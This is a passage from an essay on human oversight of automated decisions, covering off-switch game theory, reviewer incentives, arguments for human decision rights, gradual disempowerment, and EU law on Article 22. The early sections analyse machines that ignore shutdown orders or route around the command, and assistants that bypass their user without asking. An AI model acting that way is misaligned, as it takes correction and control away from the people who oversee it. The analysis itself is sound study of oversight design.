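Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying if its model cannot account for the orders. They concluded that robots should one day choose intelligently when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until then.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the case for deference relies on the part of the machine most likely to be faulty. In his example, an action is worth either +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, while a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that leads the machine to value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. The faulty machine then rates the action above the alternative in either case, so it takes the action whatever the person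 orders. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the person's average result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, that average is negative however well she gives orders.

Adding a shutdown command does not help if the machine decides whether to follow it, because it makes that decision with the same faulty calculation. If engineers hard-code the command, the person can order the safe alternative and then shutdown. A sound machine yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the machine can find a route on which nobody can give the command. Carey also found that the trial period can miss a machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. Such a machine will record that it predicted every order correctly, and may then take the bad action forever.

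He recommended a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that still works when the rest of the design is wrong. That advice seems sound for consequential decisions, because a machine's estimate of when to ask a person is least reliable in the situations its designers overlooked.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The account holder knew everything relevant about the payment, but reviewers often know only part of the story. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

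| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can judge only by her version. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she blocks it. On 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. Always asking therefore yields an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best assistant therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

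If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, she would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and deferring every time would again be best. Partial improvements are less reliable. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing a limited message between the two, makes the best assistant defer less.

When an agent takes many steps, a person can't review them all. In Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses at each step whether to go ahead or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can change the action only if the agent asks and she is overseeing. Overman and Bayati proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains from acting more autonomously cannot harm the person by doing so. Asking must be a burden to the agent, and a single shared quantity must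 track what either player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour. They offer these conditions as specifications for designers, and the guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose incentives nobody has arranged this way. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), both players have private information, so the person can learn something from the agent's decision to ask.

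### How a better machine can weaken its reviewer

So far we have treated the person's error rate as fixed. In an organisation, it depends on how hard she tries, which depends partly on the machine.

In Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, the superior and the subordinate also choose how thoroughly to investigate. If the superior learns the answer with probability m, the subordinate's research matters only in 1 − m of cases. The subordinate works until (1 − m) · b equals the cost of a little more effort, where b is what his favourite project is worth to him. A superior who investigates everything therefore discourages him from investigating at all. Giving the subordinate formal authority makes him work harder, but he will sometimes choose projects that the superior likes less.

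Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put an AI in the superior's place. Take an officer and a machine that want the same outcome, and give the machine the final say:

1. The machine finds the best option with probability m, at no cost in effort.
2. The officer finds it with probability h, which she can raise by working harder.
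3. Her work makes a difference only when the machine has found nothing, so its expected benefit to her is (1 − m) · b · h.
4. If effort costs her h²/2, she does best at h = (1 − m) · b.
5. A better machine raises m and so lowers h.

The office gets the best option with probability m + (1 − m) · h. The table gives the results for a keen officer (b = 1) and a less motivated one (b = 0.5).

| Machine's success m | Keen officer's h | Office's success | Less motivated officer's h | Office's success |
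|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the keen officer, the office does worse with a machine that succeeds half the time than with one that succeeds a fifth of the time, or with no machine at all. Every improvement in the machine helps when the officer is less motivated. The paradox therefore depends on how good the officer would have been without the machine and how sharply her effort falls. The calculation leaves out the time she saves, which the office could use elsewhere.

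When the office's and the officer's interests differ, formal authority also affects her effort. Suppose the office gets 0.8 of the full value from the officer's favourite option, and she gets half of b from the machine's. With m = 0.5 and b = 1, she chooses h = 0.5 if the machine has the final say. If she has it, she chooses h = 0.75, because nobody can overrule what she finds. The office gets 0.70 in the first case and 0.725 in the second. With these payoffs, it should leave authority with her until m reaches two thirds.

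Athey and colleagues conclude from this that an organisation may want an "unreliable" AI, deliberately worse than the technology allows, to keep its staff alert. It may even want an "antagonistic" one, whose choices staff dislike so much that they work to avoid them. Either could benefit the organisation, but a claimant who received one of the deliberate errors would have good reason to object. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same tension between a machine's accuracy and human effort.

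The machine in this model either finds the answer or offers none, so it never misleads the officer with a confident mistake. When a machine can be wrong without any sign of it, she has to decide how carefully to check every file. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives the condition under which she will accept the machine's answer without working the case out herself. Suppose she gains 5 points for a right decision, loses 5 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for the effort of thinking a case through. Working it out herself is then worthwhile only if she is more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the machine. An officer who would be right 85% of the time will sensibly accept the answers of software that is right 80% of the time.

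Paying a reviewer for accuracy becomes more expensive as the machine improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) considers a reviewer who earns R for each correct result. If the machine errs at rate r and her effort h equals her chance of catching an error, each unit of effort raises her expected pay by R · r. If the burden of that effort is equivalent to losing h²/2 in pay, she chooses h = R · r. To have her catch half the errors, her employer must pay 5 per correct result when the machine errs 10% of the time, 50 when it errs 1% of the time, and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an earlier version of this result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who named it the human-AI contracting paradox.

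Yin and colleagues proved that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem, even with random spot checks, although the minimum cost may grow much more slowly under better rules. Their proof assumes that pay cannot be negative, which rules out fining reviewers for mistakes. They propose planting errors, as Pistillo and colleagues suggested for testing reviewers, and rewarding reviewers for catching them. If 5% of files contain a planted error and catching one earns a bonus of 10, the reviewer chooses h = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 however good the machine is. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per file. This works only if the reviewer cannot tell planted errors from real ones.

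### What the models assume about the reviewer

The modellers chose the values of f, s, β and b, which describe the reviewer. A change in the machine can make it both more important and harder to guess these values correctly. Suppose the banking agent improves until only 2 in 100 of its proposals would cancel the rent. Acting without review is then worth 9.4, and a perfect review is worth 9.8. An account holder who errs equally often on good and bad proposals is now worth asking only if their error rate is below 4%, whereas before the improvement it only had to be below one third.

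Higher stakes can reverse that conclusion. If the rare mistake costs 1,000 instead of 20, acting is worth −10.2, so without a reviewer the agent would do best to stop. Asking is worth 9.8 − 9.8f − 20s, before any cost of review. A perfect reviewer makes the agent useful again, but one who allows every good proposal and misses half the disastrous ones brings the value down to −0.2, which is worse than never letting the agent act. The case for asking therefore depends largely on s, the reviewer's rate of missing rare and serious errors.

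That rate is unlikely to stay constant as the machine improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, and notes that even motivated reviewers can handle only so many cases. In its example, AI-assisted development triples the applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), reviewers' effort also depends on how capable they think the AI is, and they may be wrong about that.

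The off-switch game also assumes that the person has her own knowledge of U. An officer who reads only the software's summary of a file lacks this independent knowledge and will tend to make the same mistakes as the software. Simulated reviewers cannot supply the missing numbers either. Overman and Bayati tested their game on realistic tasks, such as granting guests access to a smart lock, but a language model played the human.

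*READY or Not* (2026) describes a method for testing AI agents before companies deploy them. The method treats the success rate of human review as something to measure, or at least to state as an assumption.

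## Arguments for and against reserving decisions to people

If only results count, as in these models, a rule that people must decide can harm those it should protect. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave way to pressure from residents and stopped using a machine-learning tool that identified defective water pipes. As the legal scholar Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision*, the people who took over the choice had a far lower hit rate. The general argument against reserving decisions has four steps:

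1. Officials and software both make mistakes.
2. For some decisions the software makes fewer, as several studies of bail have found.
3. Requiring an official to decide then adds mistakes.
4. The extra mistakes fall on claimants, defendants and patients.

If officers get 5% of 10,000 housing claims wrong and the software would get 3% wrong, keeping the officers means 200 more wrong decisions.

The second step requires a right answer that someone can check later. A court can check whether a defendant turned up for trial, but critics doubt that anyone can measure a propensity to violence or a teacher's contribution to a class. Huq accepts the argument for predictions but still thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations,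 and that those who stress human failings overlook how complex such decisions are. Huq argues against appeals of this kind that giving officials more room for empathy also leaves more room for prejudice.

### Inconsistent judges

Even officials who are right on average can treat similar people very differently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, and separate it from bias, the average error:

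average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a family should get an emergency grant of €1,000. Half the officers would award €1,200 and half €800, so their bias is zero, their noise is €200 and their average squared error is 40,000. Software that always awards €1,100 has a bias of €100 and no noise, so its average squared error is 10,000. By this measure the software is four times better, even though it always awards €100 too much.

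From 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which had worked as a very simple algorithm. Crystal Yang, whom Huq cites, found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive six months more. She also found that racial disparities grew.

Some of that variation may have been justified, since judges could now respond to circumstances the guidelines left out. Huq doubts this, but concedes that nobody can call a disparity unwarranted without a view of why the state punishes people. Consistency can also make an error harder to escape. The woman who was holding her brother's deposit might have found a more careful officer at another desk, but the same software would refuse her at every desk in the country. A defender of software can reply that engineers need to correct such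 an error only once, if somebody finds it.

People can also reduce noise themselves, which weakens it as an argument for machines. If four officers assess the grant independently and the office averages their figures, the error falls from 40,000 to 10,000, the same as the software's. That takes four times the staff, so it may suit prison sentences better than emergency grants.

### Whether a human reviewer helps

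Huq argues mainly against the legal right to have a person decide. He considers what such a right might protect, including accuracy, a chance to take part and treatment as an individual, and finds that none of these justifies it in general.

Huq is most troubled by the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. Her case seems to support giving everyone access to such an official, but Huq replies that reviewers also overturn correct decisions and that people with bad claims will appeal too.

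Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful refusals and 10% of the correct ones. This corrects 40 errors but adds 95 mistaken grants, so total errors rise from 50 to 105. But this count treats all errors alike. If losing a home is at least two and a half times as bad as paying a benefit in error, the reviews do more good than harm, before counting staff costs. Huq's objection is therefore much weaker for housing benefit than for decisions where both mistakes do similar harm.

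Some people value a hearing even when it doesn't change the outcome. But Huq points out that a criminal court can baffle a defendant as thoroughly as an algorithm can. He adds that it is often humiliating to stand before an official who ranks you in a few minutes and may dislike you. He mentions an automated therapist that users found easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". Those users could close the app whenever they liked, but a tenant can't opt out of a refusal, so the example supports letting software conduct interviews more than letting it make decisions.

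Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The software would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards, and agencies would audit whole systems instead of reviewing cases one by one. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* extends this to a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public may eventually call for decisions by AI.

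An audit might fix the system that flagged Taylor but would not by itself reverse the refusal she had already received. Huq answers that an error alone does not prove that the state wronged her, since criminal trials also tolerate some wrongful convictions. But a convicted defendant can appeal, which weakens the comparison.

### Judging and calculating

Weizenbaum, who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, argued in a 1976 book for reserving decisions to people, while conceding that machines may be good at them. According to SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of that book, he distinguished *deciding*, a computation that can eventually be programmed, from *choosing*, which comes from judgement and involves things that aren't calculated, such as emotion. *Judging Computation* quotes a passage in which he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements,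 but that "they ought not be given such tasks". In his view, even a correct verdict would rest on grounds that no person should be willing to accept.

One can object that officials calculate too, for example when they check a pension applicant's date of birth. Many decisions with serious effects simply follow a rule, so Weizenbaum's argument reserves fewer decisions for people than it may seem to.

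Where judgement is needed, opponents of reserving decisions to people have to argue that the grounds for a decision matter only because they affect its result. Weizenbaum denied this, and no test of accuracy could settle the disagreement. A defendant could understand his position and still prefer a shorter sentence from a machine to a longer one from a wise judge. Weizenbaum's separate claim that computers lack compassion and wisdom is easier to challenge, because language models can now write verdicts that sound compassionate. He would presumably have called that imitation, having seen users confide in ELIZA, a program that did little more than turn their own sentences back on them.

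### A judge who could be in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a more specific reason why the decider should be human. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be open to judgement under the same laws. A juror can imagine being in the defendant's place, so the verdict is a form of self-rule. A machine can never serve a prison term, so by this reasoning courts should not let machines impose them unless machines can also be defendants.

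Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts the ideal of role-reversible judgment for human judges but thinks it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, a judge who could face the same law has a reason not to make it cruel. A machine with no interests of its own may not need that restraint, though the people who configure it would.

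As generative AI spread, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez reinforced their original argument in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They argue that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. They think this would remain true if machines produced better results by every measure. Huq had already questioned how far mercy can support such an argument, since nobody is entitled to it and it is becoming rare even in criminal courts. That is a good objection to an individual right to mercy, but a less convincing one to keeping an institution in which mercy can still happen.

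The ideal suits a jury drawn from the public much better than it suits officials. A senior official with a secure salary and a paid-off house will probably never claim housing benefit, but few people would say this disqualifies her from deciding claims.

### Each case on its merits

The woman with her brother's deposit might complain more simply that the software refused her because of what is usually true of other people. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) calls what she wants *individual justice*, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Software that learns from past cases cannot do this, so Binns concludes that only human judgement can.

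Huq objects that good human judgement also relies on generalisations, and that a machine can take account of individual facts. He sets out the version of the complaint he finds most plausible with an example in the style of the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Both have good reason for their belief, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been red.

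Huq sees nothing wrong with using statistical evidence for predictions, since governments already rely on it when they require seat belts or vaccinations. The kind of evidence matters more when assigning blame, because punishment deters only if it depends on what people actually did. A court that convicts on statistics alone would convict the same person whether or not they committed the crime. Huq adds that deterrence is the state's interest, so defendants have little reason to complain if it is missing.

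Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that punishing people on the basis of predictions is incompatible with *negative retributivism*, the view that the state may punish only people who deserve it, and no more than they deserve. Giving a defendant a longer sentence because people with similar records often reoffend punishes the defendant for what others did, even if the prediction becomes more accurate.

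Huq's example also shows how software could meet part of Binns's demand. A program that reads the brother's letter, and would answer differently without it, responds to her case much as the friend responds to the screen. Whether that is enough depends on whether individual justice is about which facts count or who weighs them. Binns takes the second view, but acknowledges that individual justice conflicts with consistency and that staff may distribute it unevenly, for example by reading the files of articulate claimants more closely.

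### Responsibility and legitimacy

When a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that we hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. Since the machine's maker and operator can't predict what it will do, neither can fairly be blamed, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

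One way to close the gap in responsibility is to hold people responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable machine, as the law may hold a dog's owner liable for a bite. Parliament can pass such a rule, and it would get an injured person compensated, but it would not necessarily give them someone who knows why the harm happened and can admit wrongdoing.

Requiring a person to sign each decision is a poor remedy too. If the officer who signs lacks the knowledge or power that Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, she can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure she could not prevent. The gap is therefore a reason to have someone who understands the system and answers for it, but that person need not handle every case.

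Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is concerned with the people who have to obey. *Algocracy* is his term for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. His argument has three steps:

1. A process that coerces people is legitimate only if they can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

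Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. The workers know the system's purpose but cannot find anything without its directions. That may be tolerable in a warehouse, but he thinks citizens under coercion are owed more than knowledge of the general purpose and must be able to examine the factors that determine the result.

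Danaher does not find human review satisfactory. Reviewers cannot assess a program that is too complex to interpret. If only experts can interpret it, everyone else has to trust them, which replaces rule by algorithms with rule by experts. Giving each citizen an AI assistant might only shift the problem. Danaher also notes that in chess teams of people and computers, top-ranked players could be a handicap because they were too inclined to second-guess the program.

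He doesn't conclude that governments should ban such systems. Algorithms can help understaffed tax offices catch evaders, and carefully built ones may be less prejudiced than officials. But he ends pessimistically, concerned that people may no longer understand or control these valuable systems.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) disputes the first step. Volkov argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so standards for human rulers apply to them with less force. He concludes only that critics of rule by algorithm need a better basis for their objection, not that such rule is legitimate. Danaher could answer that the minister who installed the software still has all those obligations, and that she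 violates them if she cannot explain its refusals.

### Many sensible delegations

All these arguments examine one decision, or one kind of decision, at a time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if every single delegation made sense:

1. Governments, companies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
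2. AI can replace people in more and more of these roles, and competition rewards whoever replaces them first.
3. Each replacement leaves an institution less dependent on people, who can then achieve less by striking, quitting or refusing to cooperate.
4. Losses in one area weaken people in others, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the state.
5. People may end up unable to correct any of these institutions, though no machine ever seized power.

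The mechanism resembles pollution. A ministry that replaces 300 caseworkers with AI saves 300 salaries, while its contribution to the general loss of human influence is too small for anyone to notice. Neither it nor the next ministry has a reason to stop. Unlike in the sequence that Bertino and colleagues feared, people could lose influence this way even while paying full attention.

People may not lose political power when AI takes over their work. Machines took over most farm work, and farm labourers' descendants ended up with more political power. People could also keep their votes and own shares in the companies that employ AI. But the labourers moved into factories and offices that needed them, where they could stop production by walking out. If AI can do those jobs too, votes and property rights would have to protect people who no longer have that bargaining power. No past case is similar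 enough to show whether they could.

Requiring a clerk to sign off on each decision would not help much if she approves whatever the software proposes. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) instead suggests banning AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The ban would have no expiry date, because some of the reasons for it do not expire. It could prevent a dramatic loss of control. But the AI that replaces the caseworkers might pursue exactly the objectives the ministry had set, in which case the ban would not apply and the gradual loss of control would continue.

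### The person on the other side of the desk

A careful officer with plenty of time can still leave the claimant with no say. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on human oversight usually examines whether the operator, such as a judge, doctor or caseworker, still judges soundly. Ji asks whether the person affected has room to "understand, question, and reshape" what is being decided.

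Telling people how to get a different result is not enough. A benefit office could tell the woman to keep less than the limit in her account for three months, but that advice would not let her question whether a bank balance is a good measure of what she owns. Ji argues that software often settles which measure to use before anyone decides a case, by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score.

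The title refers to the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. A person *opts* when she knowingly faces a choice that will change her life and that she cannot easily undo, and *drifts* when circumstances carry her into such a change. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. One example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, then promised him a 100,000-yuan contract and named a place to meet the agent. When nobody came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to demand an explanation. He had made every decision himself, so a rule reserving decisions to people would not have helped him.

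Ji acknowledges that parents, teachers and job markets also shape what people want, but argues that AI can quickly produce a finished plan, compressing what would otherwise be a slow process of trying things out and changing one's mind. Ji does not measure this effect, and a good careers adviser may do something similar. The remedies are more concrete. Ji proposes lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, chances to revisit it, and help for people to return to paths they gave up. Ji wants these above all for people with few other advisers and little room for error.

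"Reshape" would be more workable if it meant that a claimant could challenge both the facts and the measure, and that someone with the power to change each had to reply. The office could not function if every claimant could rewrite the rules.

### Bans, opt-outs and appeals

*The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes three rights that people often run together. The first allows someone to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer. The second lets them opt out and have a person decide from the start. The third excludes machines from certain decisions altogether. The arguments for reserving decisions support different ones, and they respond differently to better machines:

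| Reason for involving people | If machines become more accurate | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People catch the machine's errors | It weakens, and fails once reviewers do more harm than good | A right to contest |
| Judgement differs from calculation | Unaffected | A ban where rules cannot settle the matter |
| The judge could stand in the defendant's place | Unaffected | A ban, mainly for criminal verdicts and sentences |
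| Individual justice | Unaffected for punishment, weaker for predictions | A ban on punishing by prediction, a right to contest elsewhere |
| Responsibility gaps | Fewer harms, but the gap remains for each one | A person who answers for the system |
| Legitimacy | Stronger, because accuracy tempts governments to accept opaque systems | Limits on opaque systems, and a right to contest that people can use |
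| Gradual disempowerment | Stronger, because replacing people pays better | Collective limits on delegation |
| The position of the person judged | Unaffected | A right to contest the measure as well as the result |

Danaher's argument would be much weaker if machines could give truthful explanations of their decisions that ordinary citizens understood, even if the machines made no fewer mistakes.

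None of these arguments leads naturally to a right to opt out of automated decisions. If machines should never sentence anyone, a defendant's consent doesn't make it acceptable. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) accordingly proposes red lines where nominal consent cannot legitimise high-stakes automation. If the only objection is that machines make mistakes, a right of appeal reaches more of the people harmed, because most learn that they needed a person only after they have been refused. An opt-out does respect the preferences of people who care who decides, but fairness would then seem to require letting a claimant choose a machine if she expects an official to be prejudiced against her.

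A right to contest is easier to defend than a ban because it keeps the machine's benefits, and because offices can test Huq's objection to it by counting how many reversals were correct. It does nothing about gradual disempowerment, since the claimant in each case may have nothing to complain about. *The right to human decision* raises a practical difficulty with a ban, which is that the line between a human and an AI decision is not always clear and will blur further as people decide together with AI. A court that excludes machines from sentencing would still have to determine whether a judge has decided the case if she asks a language model for a draft, changes two lines and signs it.

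## Laws on automated decisions about individuals

France has limited judges' use of automated profiles since January 1978, when parliament passed a data protection law after an outcry over plans to link government files. Under Article 2, a court decision that assessed human behaviour could not rest on automated processing that produced a profile of the person or their personality. A judge would break a rule like this if she based a sentence on a language model's estimate of how dangerous the defendant is, even if she rewrote every line of the model's draft. She could still use the model to tidy up her own reasoning. The rule was looser for administrative and private decisions that assessed behaviour, which could not rest *solely* on such processing. A bank manager could therefore use a customer's profile as long as she had some other ground for her decision.

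Most later laws kept the word "solely", so an organisation can avoid them by adding a second ground for the decision or involving a person in it. Much of the legislation and case law since then has tried to make that harder.

### From 1978 to the GDPR

The EU's data protection directive of 1995 extended the French idea to all member states. Article 15 covered decisions with legal or other significant effects that were based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. A company could automate a decision about a contract if the person got what they had asked for. Otherwise, it needed safeguards, such as a chance for the person to put their point of view.

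The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and dropped this difference between grants and refusals. Article 22 of the GDPR applies under three conditions:

1. Someone or something has made a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, including profiling.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similar degree.

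The second condition helps the woman who was holding her brother's deposit. The software that refused her only compared a bank balance with a limit. Because it drew up no profile of her, the French law of 1978 would not have covered the refusal, and the 1995 directive might not have either. The GDPR, however, mentions profiling only as one example of automated processing. The EU regulators' guidance gives speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making that need not involve profiling.

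An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, legislators choose the safeguards. Benefit offices act under such laws, so the woman's right to reach an official depends largely on which country she lives in.

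German law would protect her fairly well. The general law on administrative procedure permits fully automated decisions only where a statute allows them and the authority has no discretion or judgement to exercise. The law on social benefits permits them only if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also requires an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts that the claimant has supplied and the automated procedure would miss, so the authority would have to consider a letter explaining whose money is in the account.

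France's Constitutional Council set a different limit in 2018. Public authorities may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules, unless they control and validate it. This addresses Wiener's worry about machines that learn, but it would still allow a fixed rule that ignores letters.

### Who counts as involved

EU data protection regulators published guidance in 2018 to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by appointing a token reviewer. Under this guidance, someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result does not count as a human reviewer. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements overlap with Wagner's checklist and the first two conditions of Sterz and colleagues, but omit the reviewer's workload and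 motives.

The officer who clicks "approve" on unread refusals is therefore in the loop, but her refusals still count as solely automated. If a colleague reads the brother's letter carefully, misunderstands it and refuses the claim, Article 22 does not apply, and the woman can only appeal under ordinary administrative law. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, distinguishes two roles for human review in British data protection law. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also one of the duties the law places on organisations. An organisation can thus have a person review the case before the decision or offer a review afterwards, and that choice determines what rights the claimant has.

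In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's claim that at least two employees had to agree before the company deactivated a driver's account for fraud, and concluded that these decisions were not solely automated. The court of appeal reversed this in April 2023. The agreement of two employees was not enough, because Uber had not shown that their part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

### When the score is the decision

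In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether the decision the law should examine was the credit agency's or the lender's. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates and sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

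The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when granting, refusing or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case reported that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. The Court of Justice reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because the bank responsible for the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not be responsible for the decision. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has complained.

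The ruling makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process, because in practice the Court read "solely" much more like "mainly". Even if a loan officer at the bank reads the whole file, the score can still count as a solely automated decision by SCHUFA.

The ruling's effect is less clear for scores that an organisation calculates for its own staff, like the red mark on a housing file. The phrase "draws strongly" would cover many such marks, but the benefit office both runs the software and decides the claim, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise there. Override rates also matter legally, because a bank whose staff approve 2 in 100 applicants with low scores will struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the scores. It could argue that its staff reached the same conclusions independently, but it would need records of what they looked at.

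In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result may be. If an agency invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

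The French law of 1978 had already given people the right to know and contest the reasoning used in automated processing when an organisation uses the results against them. The Court's version of this right helps people find errors. If the woman were told, "With €4,000 less in your account, you would have qualified", she would learn that the software had counted her brother's money. But the ruling does not require anyone to defend the choice of measure, and Ji thinks claimants should be able to challenge that choice.

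### Uber's drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers on its platform, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far. The case began with a complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, made in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case with the Dutch authority. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It had already fined the company €10 million in 2023 over the information it gave drivers and €290 million in 2024 over data transfers outside the EU.

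The authority objected to temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and to temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. It found no human intervention in these decisions. The decisions met the third condition because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn anything. It matters for other companies that short suspensions count as significant, because a platform may be more willing to automate a suspension than a dismissal.

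*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters, August 2026) reports that the regulator's decision covers incidents between 2018 and 2022, including suspensions of drivers whom Uber's systems suspected of taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" with such major consequences.

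Uber said it would appeal the fine, which the authority calculated as a fraction of the company's turnover in 2025. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. It also pointed out that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The appeal may depend on whether anyone looked at the ratings cases before the accounts closed. If Uber can show that someone did, the court will have to consider again whether that person's part was more than symbolic.

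### The plan to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would recast Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which an organisation may make a significant decision by automated means alone. The three exceptions would stay, but an organisation could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. At present, a bank with plenty of loan officers has difficulty arguing that it needs software to refuse applicants, and the amendment would remove most of that difficulty.

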